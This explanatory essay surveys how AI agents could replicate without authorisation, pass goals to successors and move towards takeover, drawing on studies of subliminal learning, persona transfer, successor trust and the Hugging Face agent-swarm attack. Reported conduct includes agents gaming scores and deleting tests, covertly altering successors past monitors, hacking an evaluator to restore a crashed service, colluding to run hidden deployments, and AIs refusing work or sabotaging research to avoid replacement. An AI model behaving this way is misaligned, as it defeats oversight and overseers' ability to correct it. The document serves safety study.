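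Each kind of agent in this table produces the other, even if the other is absent at first, so the table doesn't quite show two lineages that would shrink alone. A hundred coding agents alone would become 50 coding agents and 80 server agents. The evaluator's mistake is leaving some descendants out of the count.

Cadotte gives a stricter example, in which each lineage produces only its own kind but reproduces better when the other is around. One lineage might supply stolen credentials while the other supplies computing capacity. If x is the size of the partner lineage, measured in units of 256 agents, the lineage's multiplier is

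m(x) = 0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x).

With no partner, x is 0 and the lineage shrinks by a quarter each step. With 256 partners, x is 1 and the multiplier is 1.125, so the lineage grows. It breaks even at 128 partners.

Cadotte also simulated this with individual agents that reproduced at random. Lineages that started with 256 agents and were on their own shrank to about 8 after 12 generations, and none grew in 32 runs. When two such lineages shared a network and could help each other, both grew in all 32 runs, each reaching about 5,000 agents on average. With both present but the help switched off, they shrank, so the help caused the growth.

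The balance between the lineages can matter more than their combined size. According to the equation, lineages of 512 and about 26 agents would die out, because the large one gets too little help and shrinks before the small one can catch up. Lineages of 256 and 64 would shrink at first and then grow, despite having fewer agents in total. An evaluator who knew only the totals would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

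Defenders can even help copies spread by changing their rules at the wrong moment. Suppose unauthorised agents run on two clusters of machines. Under rule A, defenders clear both clusters, but each agent on cluster 2 first places two copies on cluster 1. Rule B is the same, except that agents on cluster 1 place the copies on cluster 2. If defenders keep either rule in force, all the agents disappear within two steps. If they alternate, starting with rule A, ten agents on cluster 2 become 20 on cluster 1, then 40 on cluster 2, and keep doubling at each step.

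The flaws in real defences would be less neat, but Cadotte finds the same problem in a milder version where some agents survive in every position. Of the 256 possible eight-step schedules, 58 led to growth when repeated. Keeping each rule in force for at least two steps in a row guaranteed long-run decline. These are mathematical examples, and no one has yet reported such an effect among real AI agents.

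### How selection could favour copies that spread

Some copies may be better at spreading than others. If they pass this advantage on to their own copies, the better spreaders make up a growing share of the population. Biologists call this *natural selection*, and it doesn't require any agent to want to multiply.

Copies with identical weights may still carry different instructions, working notes or code. For example, an agent might write in its notes that it should launch helpers whenever a task slows down. If its helpers inherit the notes, they will launch more helpers, and eventually most of the agents may carry that advice, whether or not it improves the work. Retraining could also make the copies' weights differ.

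Cadotte works through a case with ten agents. Nine are careful and have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity. One is leaky and has a 51% chance. In each generation, each careful agent leaves one successor and each leaky agent leaves two, all of the same type as their parent. The average chance of a leak starts at 6% and rises to 10% after one generation and 16% after two. It would therefore be within a safety limit of 11% after one generation but exceed it after two, although neither type of agent had changed its behaviour.

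Controls can speed this up by removing the agents that are easiest to catch. Suppose that in each generation a defence halves the careful agents' reproduction, while the leaky agent evades it and leaves one successor. Over eight generations, the defence lowers the expected number of unauthorised copies slightly, from 4.8 to about 4.3, but almost every remaining agent is then leaky. If the company keeps topping the population back up to ten by copying the survivors, the expected number of unauthorised copies rises to about 22. Antibiotics can have the same effect when they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

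Chance also matters in small populations. In Cadotte's simplest random example, one careful and one leaky agent compete for two places, and the leaky type has twice the reproductive weight. The leaky type ends up with both places 80% of the time, and the careful type does the other 20%.

Selection makes the steady leaks of the earlier example more worrying. Even in a shrinking lineage, each copy is another chance for a better spreader to appear. The first 20 steps produce about 187 leaks, and each leak starts a lineage that averages five copy-steps in total, where a copy-step is one copy running for one step. If each copy-step had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a variant with m above 1, the chance of at least one such variant would be about 61%. That variant might still die out through bad luck, but if it didn't, its lineage could grow without new leaks.

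There is no good evidence that this kind of evolution has happened among deployed AI systems. Cadotte acknowledges that today's systems generally have only some of the features such evolution requires. In Anthropic's contained tests, successors inherited and revised their parents' working notes, and performance improved over generations. These results show inheritance and change, but not that inherited differences affected how many descendants each agent left.

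The OpenAI incidents fell short in a similar way. Later agents picked up practices and tools from earlier ones, but the agents that left the most useful notes were not copied more often as a result. Researchers deliberately built selection into the Darwin Gödel Machine, where software agents modify themselves and those with higher scores get more chances to become parents. The system also produced agents that gamed their scores. However, the developers set the rules for which agents reproduced.

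To show that selection was acting on a real population of AI agents, investigators would need to know which agent launched which, what each new agent inherited, and whether inherited differences affected how many successors each agent left.

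## Training successors: how goals could pass to the next generation

Unlike a copy, a newly trained successor learns its own weights, so it will share an older model's aims only if something in its training instils them. But a misaligned system that used this route would not have to steal weights or find a hidden machine to run them on, because the developer pays for the training run and then deploys the successor.

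### Where an AI system could influence the next one

The developer that supplies the insurer's model builds the next version in stages. Its staff and agents first collect and filter a vast body of text, which the new model learns to predict. They then train the model on examples of good answers and on practice tasks, where good attempts earn a reward. Next, they evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves. Finally, somebody decides whether to release it to customers or to the company's own researchers.

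Suppose agents running on the old model do much of this work, and the old model is too lenient towards other agents' mistakes. When the agents filter examples of code review, they keep the lenient ones, which look fine to them. When they grade practice answers, they give lenient ones high marks, so training reinforces leniency. They may not think to test for leniency in the evaluations. If an agent also writes the summary that a manager relies on for the release decision, the manager may never learn of the problem. The agents could do all this in good faith, but agents that wanted a lenient successor would have the same opportunities.

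Later stages of development can undo the effects of earlier ones, so it matters how many stages a single model handles. Suppose a flaw in the training data has a 30% chance of surviving later training, and independent evaluators catch 80% of the flaws that survive. Then 6% of flaws reach the released model. If the evaluators instead run on the same model that introduced the flaw, they may not recognise it as a flaw. If they catch only 10% of the surviving flaws, 27% of all flaws reach the released model.

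Zhou and Sehwag (2026), in *RSI Control*, found that models told to alter a successor covertly sometimes succeeded without an automated monitor noticing.

### How much of the work AI already does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that companies have handed over more of the work itself to AI than of the review or decision-making.

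Code is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure was over 90% by November. These percentages are weak evidence of who controls the research, since an engineer can decide what a program should do and have Claude write all the code.

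A second measure better reflects how much control Claude has over the work. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, instead gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

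Anthropic published these figures to give the public a view of AI development, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But company-wide averages can hide differences between projects. If Claude leads 26% of the work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. A flaw could pass from one model to the next far more easily in the second case, because people would not lead any stage of some projects. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

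Companies have a strong incentive to hand more of the work to agents. Suppose a project needs 80 days of experiments and 20 days of human review and decisions. If agents run the experiments 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, nearly all of it human work. Handing half of that human work to equally fast agents would nearly halve the total, to about 10.9 days. Before the experiments sped up, the same step would have saved only about a tenth of the total. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

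Companies have delegated decision-making to AI less than any other part of AI development. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to start large training runs or release models. In April 2026, however, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score this by the share of the performance gap between the two models that the weak supervision closes. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

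A person who formally makes a decision may also follow an agent's lead. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent changed people's minds, since some would have chosen the same option anyway. But it is a reason to doubt that a human's approval of a release guarantees independent judgement.

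Outsiders can check little of this. The fullest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. An AI system that builds its successor without people is therefore still a prospect, though Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect to have one in 2027 or 2028.

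### The misalignment cycle and what it assumes

Pistillo and colleagues fear that handing AI research to AI agents could set off a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly gives research work to a misaligned agent. The agent influences training so that the next model is misaligned too, and it distorts the evaluations so that nobody notices. The company then puts the new model to work on the one after it. Each model is more capable than the last, so it can do more damage and is better at hiding its aims. The cycle could begin while people still do much of the research, because an agent needs only enough influence to make its successor misaligned.

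The first assumption, that a company could use a misaligned agent without knowing it, is plausible. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to tell it apart from production models. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

The cycle also assumes that the agent's misalignment includes caring how its successors behave, or that it can pass to them by accident. Many kinds of misalignment meet neither condition. For example, an agent that deletes failing tests to finish sooner has no obvious reason to care how the next model behaves. To shape a successor on purpose, an agent needs an aim that outlasts its own task, and it must expect the successor to serve that aim. A cautious AI system might doubt this enough to avoid building a successor.

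Finally, the cycle has to survive every generation. If a misaligned model has a 70% chance of producing a misaligned successor, the chance of five misaligned successors in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17%. This makes the cycle look fragile, but new misalignment can also arise in a lineage that was free of it. Suppose that a misaligned model's successor is misaligned with probability p, and a well-aligned model's successor with probability q. In the long run, the share of misaligned generations, m, satisfies

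m = pm + q(1 − m), so m = q/(1 − p + q).

If ordinary training accidents make q equal to 5%, the results are as follows:

| Chance that a misaligned model's successor is misaligned (p) | Share of generations misaligned in the long run | Average length of a misaligned run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no inheritance) | 5% | 1.05 generations |
| 50% | 9% | 2 generations |
| 90% | 33% | 10 generations |
| 99% | 83% | 100 generations |

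Moderate inheritance makes little difference, but misalignment becomes the normal state when inheritance is nearly perfect. In this model, the most useful step for a developer is to break the link between generations, for example by having people or an unrelated model do the evaluations. The probabilities are illustrative. Nobody has measured p or q for a leading company's models, and both would probably change as models become more capable.

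Good aims could pass on in the same way. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, but it also thinks well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* provides some evidence for the hopeful case. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten faults in smaller models, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

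The agents' best methods also beat experienced human researchers' ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed ideas. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because each of their best methods came from about 150 scored attempts and the researchers could not refine their ideas. The more serious limitation is that people chose the faults and the tests, so the agents showed only that they can fix faults people already know how to measure. The misalignment cycle concerns faults that the evaluations miss.

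### Traits that pass on by accident

A successor can pick up a trait from an older model even if nobody intends it, partly because developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Developers can remove text that openly expresses an unwanted trait, but the successor may still pick up the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything else and trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers alone. After this training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

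A toy model shows how a preference can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. The teacher has a = 0 and b = 1, so it prefers owls and its answer is 1. A student starts from 0 and trains only to match that answer. Training raises both weights equally, because each contributes equally to the answer, and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student now has a preference for owls, and no filter on the numbers could have prevented this, since the number 1 is harmless.

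Suppose the student comes from a different family and answers a − b to the question about numbers. To match the teacher's 1, training moves a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, so the student ends up disliking owls. Real models have billions of weights, and between unrelated models such effects would tend not to push in any consistent direction. Goals are therefore more likely to pass this way when each new model starts from the same original weights than when the developer starts afresh each time. The owl experiment is also an extreme case, because the student trained only on the teacher's output, while a real training run mixes many sources.

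Selection offers another accidental route. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project by a single researcher, gave small models a value, such as a taste for risky gambles, and then let them train on their own answers. In each round, a model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher measured the *spread*, which is how much the answers varied in riskiness, and the *agreement*, which is the correlation between the judge's preferences and riskiness. The next round's value was then roughly

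new value ≈ old value + spread × agreement.

For example, if half of a model's answers choose the gamble, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, that share rises to about 65% after one round. If the agreement is −0.5 instead, it falls to about 35%. The share changes more slowly once the answers become alike, because the judge has less to choose between.

The judge might favor risky answers only because they sound more confident. Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, some models became more risk-seeking and others less. Even so, a formula using measurements from the first round predicted a model's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. A developer could get an early warning of drift this way if it knew which value to measure. The models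 were small and the runs short, so the formula may not hold for the much more complicated training of leading models.

### A persona that helped train its own replacement

Unlike the older model in the owl experiment, a *persona* in another experiment could choose what to pass on. A persona is a stable character that a model can adopt. In 2025, some personas on OpenAI's GPT-4o spread by persuading users to paste certain prompts into new conversations. OpenAI suppressed them by training later models against them, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and eventually withdrawing GPT-4o from its chat service. Researchers then took one of these "awakened" personas from Reddit and tested whether it could spread through training instead.

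The researchers first gave the persona a favourable starting point by training a version of GPT-4o on 224 conversations to support it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed this model, explained how training works and asked what a successor should keep. Claude turned the answers into a specification that included topics to cover, behaviour to encourage and habits to avoid. It then played the user in 50 new conversations while the persona wrote the replies. The researchers trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on those 50 conversations alone.

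To test whether each model had adopted the persona, the researchers showed it seven descriptions of identities, including the persona, and had it rate how it would feel about switching to each one, from −2 to +2. The preference score is the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. The researchers left out the prompt that normally sets up the persona, so any preference had to come from the model's weights.

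| Model | Conversations in training | Preference for the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 0 | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o trained by the researchers | 224 | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o trained on the persona's replies | 50 | +1.38 |
| Ordinary Llama | 0 | +0.25 |
| Llama trained on the persona's replies | 50 | +0.42 |

The successor scored higher than the model that directed its training, with fewer than a quarter as many conversations. The transfer to Llama was weak, possibly because the replies were in GPT-4o's style. Each score comes from only four trials, so small differences mean little, but the change from −1.08 to +1.38 is large.

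The researchers also showed the original persona pairs of replies, one its own and one from the successor, and asked it to pick its own. When both models had the persona's prompt, it was right on 58% of 50 questions. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 71%, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When the successor had no prompt, the original identified its own replies 98% of the time. Training had made the successor favour the persona, but most of the persona's recognisable style still came from the prompt.

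The test had other weaknesses. At first, the original tended to choose exaggerated versions of itself, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this. Even then, when ordinary GPT-4o played the persona from the prompt, the original usually mistook those replies for its own and was right only 22% of the time. Its judgement is therefore poor evidence that a copy is faithful.

The persona also had a lot of help. The researchers chose it, trained the model it started on, decided that it should have a successor, supplied the training tools and ran the process. Claude did most of the planning and wrote half of each conversation. The persona contributed its view of what mattered and its own replies. Those contributions were enough to change another model's preferences, but the experiment doesn't show that the persona would have tried to do so unprompted. The experiment also measured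 attachment to an identity, which a model could have without pursuing any particular aim in its work.

### Agents that trained their own leader

A trial in the AI Village, a public project in which AI agents work together over long periods, gave agents more freedom to decide what a new model should be like. *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the project's staff asked five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) to train a leader according to their own vision. If agents tend to build successors that share their deeper aims, this trial gave them an opportunity to do so.

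The agents showed little ambition. GPT-5.5 described the leader as a manager who would delegate tasks, and Opus 4.7 proposed a model with only 8 billion parameters because it would be quick to train. Gemini suggested a larger one, but Opus ignored the suggestion and told Kimi that the group had nearly reached a consensus. The agents began with 35 training examples, ten that Opus had made up and 25 from the Village's history. They never used more than 89, though teaching a model even a simple new behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands. After ten attempts, their leader could send a chat message but could not use any other tool.

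On the third day, staff told the agents to use the most capable model they could train, which was another Kimi K2.6. The agents wrote a prompt asking for a leader that was concise, calm and keen to build consensus. They gave the prompt to the existing Kimi and trained the new model on 22 of its answers. The new Kimi was confused at first about whether it was the leader, but then directed the others for 20 hours over five days while they built a dashboard of Village statistics. It issued many orders in capital letters. The agents could have voted it out at any time, but they praised it instead.

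This is weak evidence against the idea that current agents will take any chance to pass on hidden aims. The agents here treated the job as a minor technical task and tried to finish it with little effort. But this was only one run, staff chose the final model, and a model could probably learn little more than a writing style from 22 examples. The agents also had no lasting stake in the result, because the leader was in charge of a dashboard.

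The leader also didn't behave the way the models say a leader should. When staff separately asked fresh instances about good leadership, Gemini recommended empowering people over micromanaging them, and GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanagement. But the leader these models had trained herded its team from one task to the next. What a model says about the values it would give a successor may therefore be a poor guide to the successor it would build.

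### Telling accident from intent

Suppose the developer finds that its new model is as lenient towards other agents' mistakes as the old one. The agents that prepared the training data may have passed on this habit deliberately or without noticing. The developer can't tell which by examining the new model alone, because it would be equally lenient either way.

The agents' chains of thought are the obvious place to look for evidence of intent. If an agent wrote that it was choosing examples to protect future copies from criticism, that would be strong evidence. The absence of such a statement would be weaker evidence of an accident, since an agent may not write down all its reasons, and a plan involving several agents might leave only a fragment in each one's reasoning.

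In a controlled comparison, investigators could ask the agents to prepare 100 sets of training data for their own successor and 100 for an unrelated model, with otherwise identical instructions. If about 30 sets in each group favour leniency, the agents probably have a general habit. If 30 sets for the successor do so but only five for the unrelated model, the agents are treating their successor differently. That difference could be some other reaction to the word "successor", so to suggest a plan it should also serve an aim that the agents pursue elsewhere. Agents could hide the difference if they suspect a test, so finding no difference would be less informative than finding one.

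Engineers can also test for intent by trying repairs. If the leniency came from biased examples, it should fade when they replace those examples. If it came through the hidden route in the owl experiment, it should fade when the successor learns from a model with different origins. But if it keeps returning by a new route after each repair, and only when the same agents do the work, those agents more likely intended it.

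Overseers don't need to know whether an AI passed on a goal by accident or on purpose before they act, because the goal can be just as dangerous in the successor either way. The remedy does depend on the cause. Better data or an independent judge may be enough to fix an accident, but an agent that acted on purpose has to be taken off the work entirely, since it could undo the repair.

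## Whether an AI could trust the successor it builds

A misaligned AI system that trained a more capable successor would run much the same risk as a developer that trains a misaligned model. The successor might pursue different aims and be powerful enough to get its way. If AI systems recognise this danger, some may decide not to build successors.

### Why a misaligned AI might refuse to improve itself

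The usual view is that an AI system that can improve itself probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) uses the familiar arguments for AI risk to challenge this view. If a highly capable system can have any goal, most goals make power useful, and aligning such a system is hard, then a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

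Training the successor the same way would not remove the threat, because a model can learn the wrong goal from its reward, as did the agent that ignored the coin after researchers moved it. Salib imagines a system that earns rewards for making paper clips and learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but to the first system it is a rival that wastes metal. To prevent this, the first system would have to find its own goal among billions of weights and transfer it intact, which developers also can't yet do.

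Whether an AI refrains from improving itself therefore depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or aligning an improved version. Salib argues that recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and that alignment is hardest. In that case, an AI would for some time be able to improve itself but unwilling to do so. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

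AI systems haven't slowed progress so far, and at Anthropic they have sped it up. Salib's argument is about systems that choose whether to improve themselves in pursuit of their own goals, whereas Anthropic's agents do research because people ask them to, so this speedup doesn't refute him. But it makes his argument less reassuring, because a company can have agents build their own successor without the agents ever considering whether they want one.

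There is little direct evidence about what an AI would do if it actually had the choice. In the comments on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one reader describes a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the result. The AIs in such exercises are roles taken on by players, so the anecdote shows only that players can find the argument persuasive.

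An AI that refused to build a successor could still be dangerous. Salib suggests that several such systems might cooperate to stop people from building one, for example by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code. They might coordinate better than rival companies do, because there would be few of them and identical copies could predict one another's choices. Salib presents such sabotage as a way AI systems might save people from a more dangerous AI, but it would also be secret collusion against overseers by systems whose other aims might be harmful.

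### Reasons to build one anyway

An AI could gain capacity by copying itself, which avoids the risk that training will change its goal. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would be competitors, and that such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for its own actions. That may be true of some models, but the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that gave up their own runs for the group suggests it isn't true of all. An AI could also limit competition by having its copies stop after each task.

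Faster hardware, better notes and specialised tools also carry less risk than retraining. In a reply to critics, Salib accepts that some improvements are safer than others, but warns that an AI couldn't count on undoing a change that went wrong, because once its goals had shifted, it would want to keep the new ones. This objection is weaker if the AI tests the change on a separate copy and controls whether that copy runs.

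Another way around the problem is to take small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that human-level AI systems could start by building a successor only slightly more capable than themselves. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of preserving its aims in one large jump, but a 99% chance in each of 20 small steps. Its chance of preserving them through all 20 steps would be 82%. If each step were only 90% reliable, that chance would fall to 12%, so the approach works only if the AI can check each step very well.

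The AI might also solve alignment before people do. Salib hopes that people will solve it first, since the problem would be about as hard for human-level AIs as for them. But people and AIs may work on it together. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 have already designed better training methods than experienced researchers for some known faults, so an AI system could learn how to align a successor as soon as its developer does, or sooner. A misaligned AI could then use a method for giving a model chosen aims to pass its own aims to its successor.

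An AI may also expect its developer to replace it whatever it does, which lowers the confidence it needs in a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 40% of what it wants if it stays in charge, 90% if a successor shares its aims and nothing if the successor doesn't. Building a successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of shared aims exceeds 40/90, or about 44%. But suppose the developer will certainly replace it, and a replacement it had no part in building has a 10% chance of sharing its aims. Doing nothing then gives it an expected 9% of what it wants, so influencing the replacement is worthwhile if that raises the chance of shared aims above 10%.

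The prospect of replacement can therefore reverse Salib's conclusion. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AI systems should decline such work because they are "just creating future replacements". Readers replied that an AI might reason as companies do and conclude that a rival's AI will do the work anyway. A developer could also retrain a model that refused. One reader suggested that a model in this position would have reason to pass a secret goal to its successor, a deliberate version of the misalignment cycle.

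Finally, an AI might not mind losing its own weights. It might care instead about a persona, as in the experiment where a persona helped to train its replacement, or about a group of agents, and a new model can carry on either one. The AI still has to judge whether the new model does so, and the persona in that experiment judged poorly. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* goes further and describes automated AI research as a development process "with no persistent self". If that is right, the systems involved have no reason to fear replacement, and Salib's argument doesn't apply to them.

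### An agent that acts only on proof

Ten years before Salib's first draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a stricter version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents act only when they can prove that an action meets their goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether such an agent could ever approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. An agent design *tiles* if each agent can approve a successor of the same design, like identical tiles repeating across a floor.

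Suppose agent A looks after a company's data and will take an action only if it can prove that the data will survive. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, called T. A could hand the job to agent B, which is much faster but also requires a proof in T before it acts. B will later choose among thousands of plans, and A needs B because it doesn't have time to examine them all itself.

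Take one of those plans, and let φ be the statement "this plan keeps the data safe". A can prove that B will carry out the plan only if T proves φ. To approve the handover, A also needs to prove this:

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

A relies on T for everything it does, but it can't prove in T that whatever T proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only if it already proves φ. A can therefore get the assurance it needs only by proving in T that each plan is safe, so it can't give B general approval in advance.

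Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If we add to T the assumption that φ is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

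In the example, suppose one plan would destroy the data. If T is reliable, B will never find a proof that the plan is safe and will never carry it out, so the handover is harmless. But A can't prove that B will never find such a proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that T fails to prove even one would show that T is consistent, which T can't do. A therefore turns down a successor that is as careful as itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent considering a change to its own code faces the same difficulty, because it can't confirm that its present reasoning is sound.

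The difficulty extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. It proposes weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Weaker successors and trust by probability

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be a base system T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀, where the chain ends. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow 100 handovers, but each agent would be able to prove less than the one before. The successors could be faster and know more about the world,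 but each would have less basis for trusting its own successor than its predecessor had.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless line of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. Both rely on idealised logical assumptions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a more modest arrangement in which the second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean barring changes to some parts of its code. Cadotte notes a weakness of such restrictions that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already pointed out: an agent can get around limits on changing itself by building a separate successor.

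An agent that accepts good odds instead of proof has an easier decision. If A has a 95% chance of keeping the data safe and believes that B has a 99% chance, it should hand over to B. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, which removes the obstacle but doesn't establish that such agents would trust their successors.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some positive results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. In the simplest, the agent picks its response to every possible situation in advance. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, it gains nothing by changing itself, because it could have planned the same behaviour from the start. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself, since it has already made all the decisions.

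Demski and colleagues' most realistic result covers an agent that decides one situation at a time, without knowing what it will choose later. The result depends on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one situation, and the agent must know how good its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare the second assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move.

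*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second assumption by allowing errors. If the agent might undervalue its future choice by up to 3 points, the result rules out only self-modifications that look more than 3 points better than making no change. For full trust, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, and the paper doesn't prove that it would.

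*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, offers a more realistic account of such learning. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent hasn't yet had time to prove or disprove, and improves them so that no simple betting strategy can keep exploiting them. It also handles some reasoning about the agent's own beliefs. However, Demski and colleagues note that the early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for commitments that later versions of the agent must keep. An earlier attempt to combine logical induction with their decision theory produced no theorem about trust.

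### What this means for trained neural networks

Löb's theorem has very little bearing on whether today's models would build successors, because neither the models nor the companies that train them wait for a proof before acting. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) already noted that AI's recent success had come from statistical learning instead of logic. Even for an agent that uses proofs, the theorem blocks only general trust in an equally strong reasoner. The agent may still be able to prove a particular fact about a successor, such as that the successor can't write to a certain file.

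The same caution applies to other impossibility results. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends this kind of limit to comparing an agent with a proposed modification of it. But an AI system needs to assess only the few successors it might build, and it can reject any that are too hard to check.

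Salib's informal argument applies much better to neural networks, because it depends on how hard it is to predict the goals that training will give a model, not on a demand for certainty. A model would have to judge its successor mainly by tests, as its developer does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also shows how testing can fail even when an agent's goals never change. If the agent accepts changes that raise a test score, and the score is only a proxy for what it wants, its real performance can fall while the score rises.

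*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a person building an AI and an AI building its successor as versions of the same delegation problem, and notes that the person or the AI may not fully understand their own goals. This is a practical problem for neural networks because a model's stated values can be a poor guide to its behavior, as the AI Village trial suggested. A model that tested its successor against those stated values could approve a successor that matched them but behaved quite differently from the model itself.

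## How coordination and successors together could lead to lasting power

An AI system that doubts it could train a loyal successor could instead let its developer train one and then recruit it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, described such a scenario in August 2026. In her scenario, agents inside an AI company start running additional, unauthorised agents. They weaken the systems that might detect them, recruit newer models and influence how the company trains later ones. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the hidden group gains control of the company's operations and the models it builds. By then, governments and armed forces may also depend on those models.

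In this scenario, the agents gain a foothold by colluding, and their successors keep the group going after the first agents stop running. The group's power would be lasting if people who discovered it could no longer undo it with a few months of determined effort.

### What Cotra claimed and later clarified

According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", beginning with a takeover of the AI company itself. Cotra was comparing the incident with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent typically edited some tests or found an answer file, and was not estimating the probability of a takeover. Cotra later explained that another jump of this size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to try very hard to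 keep a hidden deployment running.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that agents now pursue such aims for much longer. A typical reward hack a year earlier took minutes, and the most ambitious cases METR had described by the spring of 2026 took hours. In one of those cases, a model accidentally crashed the service that supplied its tasks and tried several ways of hacking into METR to restore it. The agents in July worked on their cheating projects for about five days, and Cotra thinks they would have continued for weeks.

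These comparisons support the claim that agents' conduct has become much more worrying, but not a figure as definite as 50%. Nobody has defined the scale, and the remaining distance could be much harder to cover.

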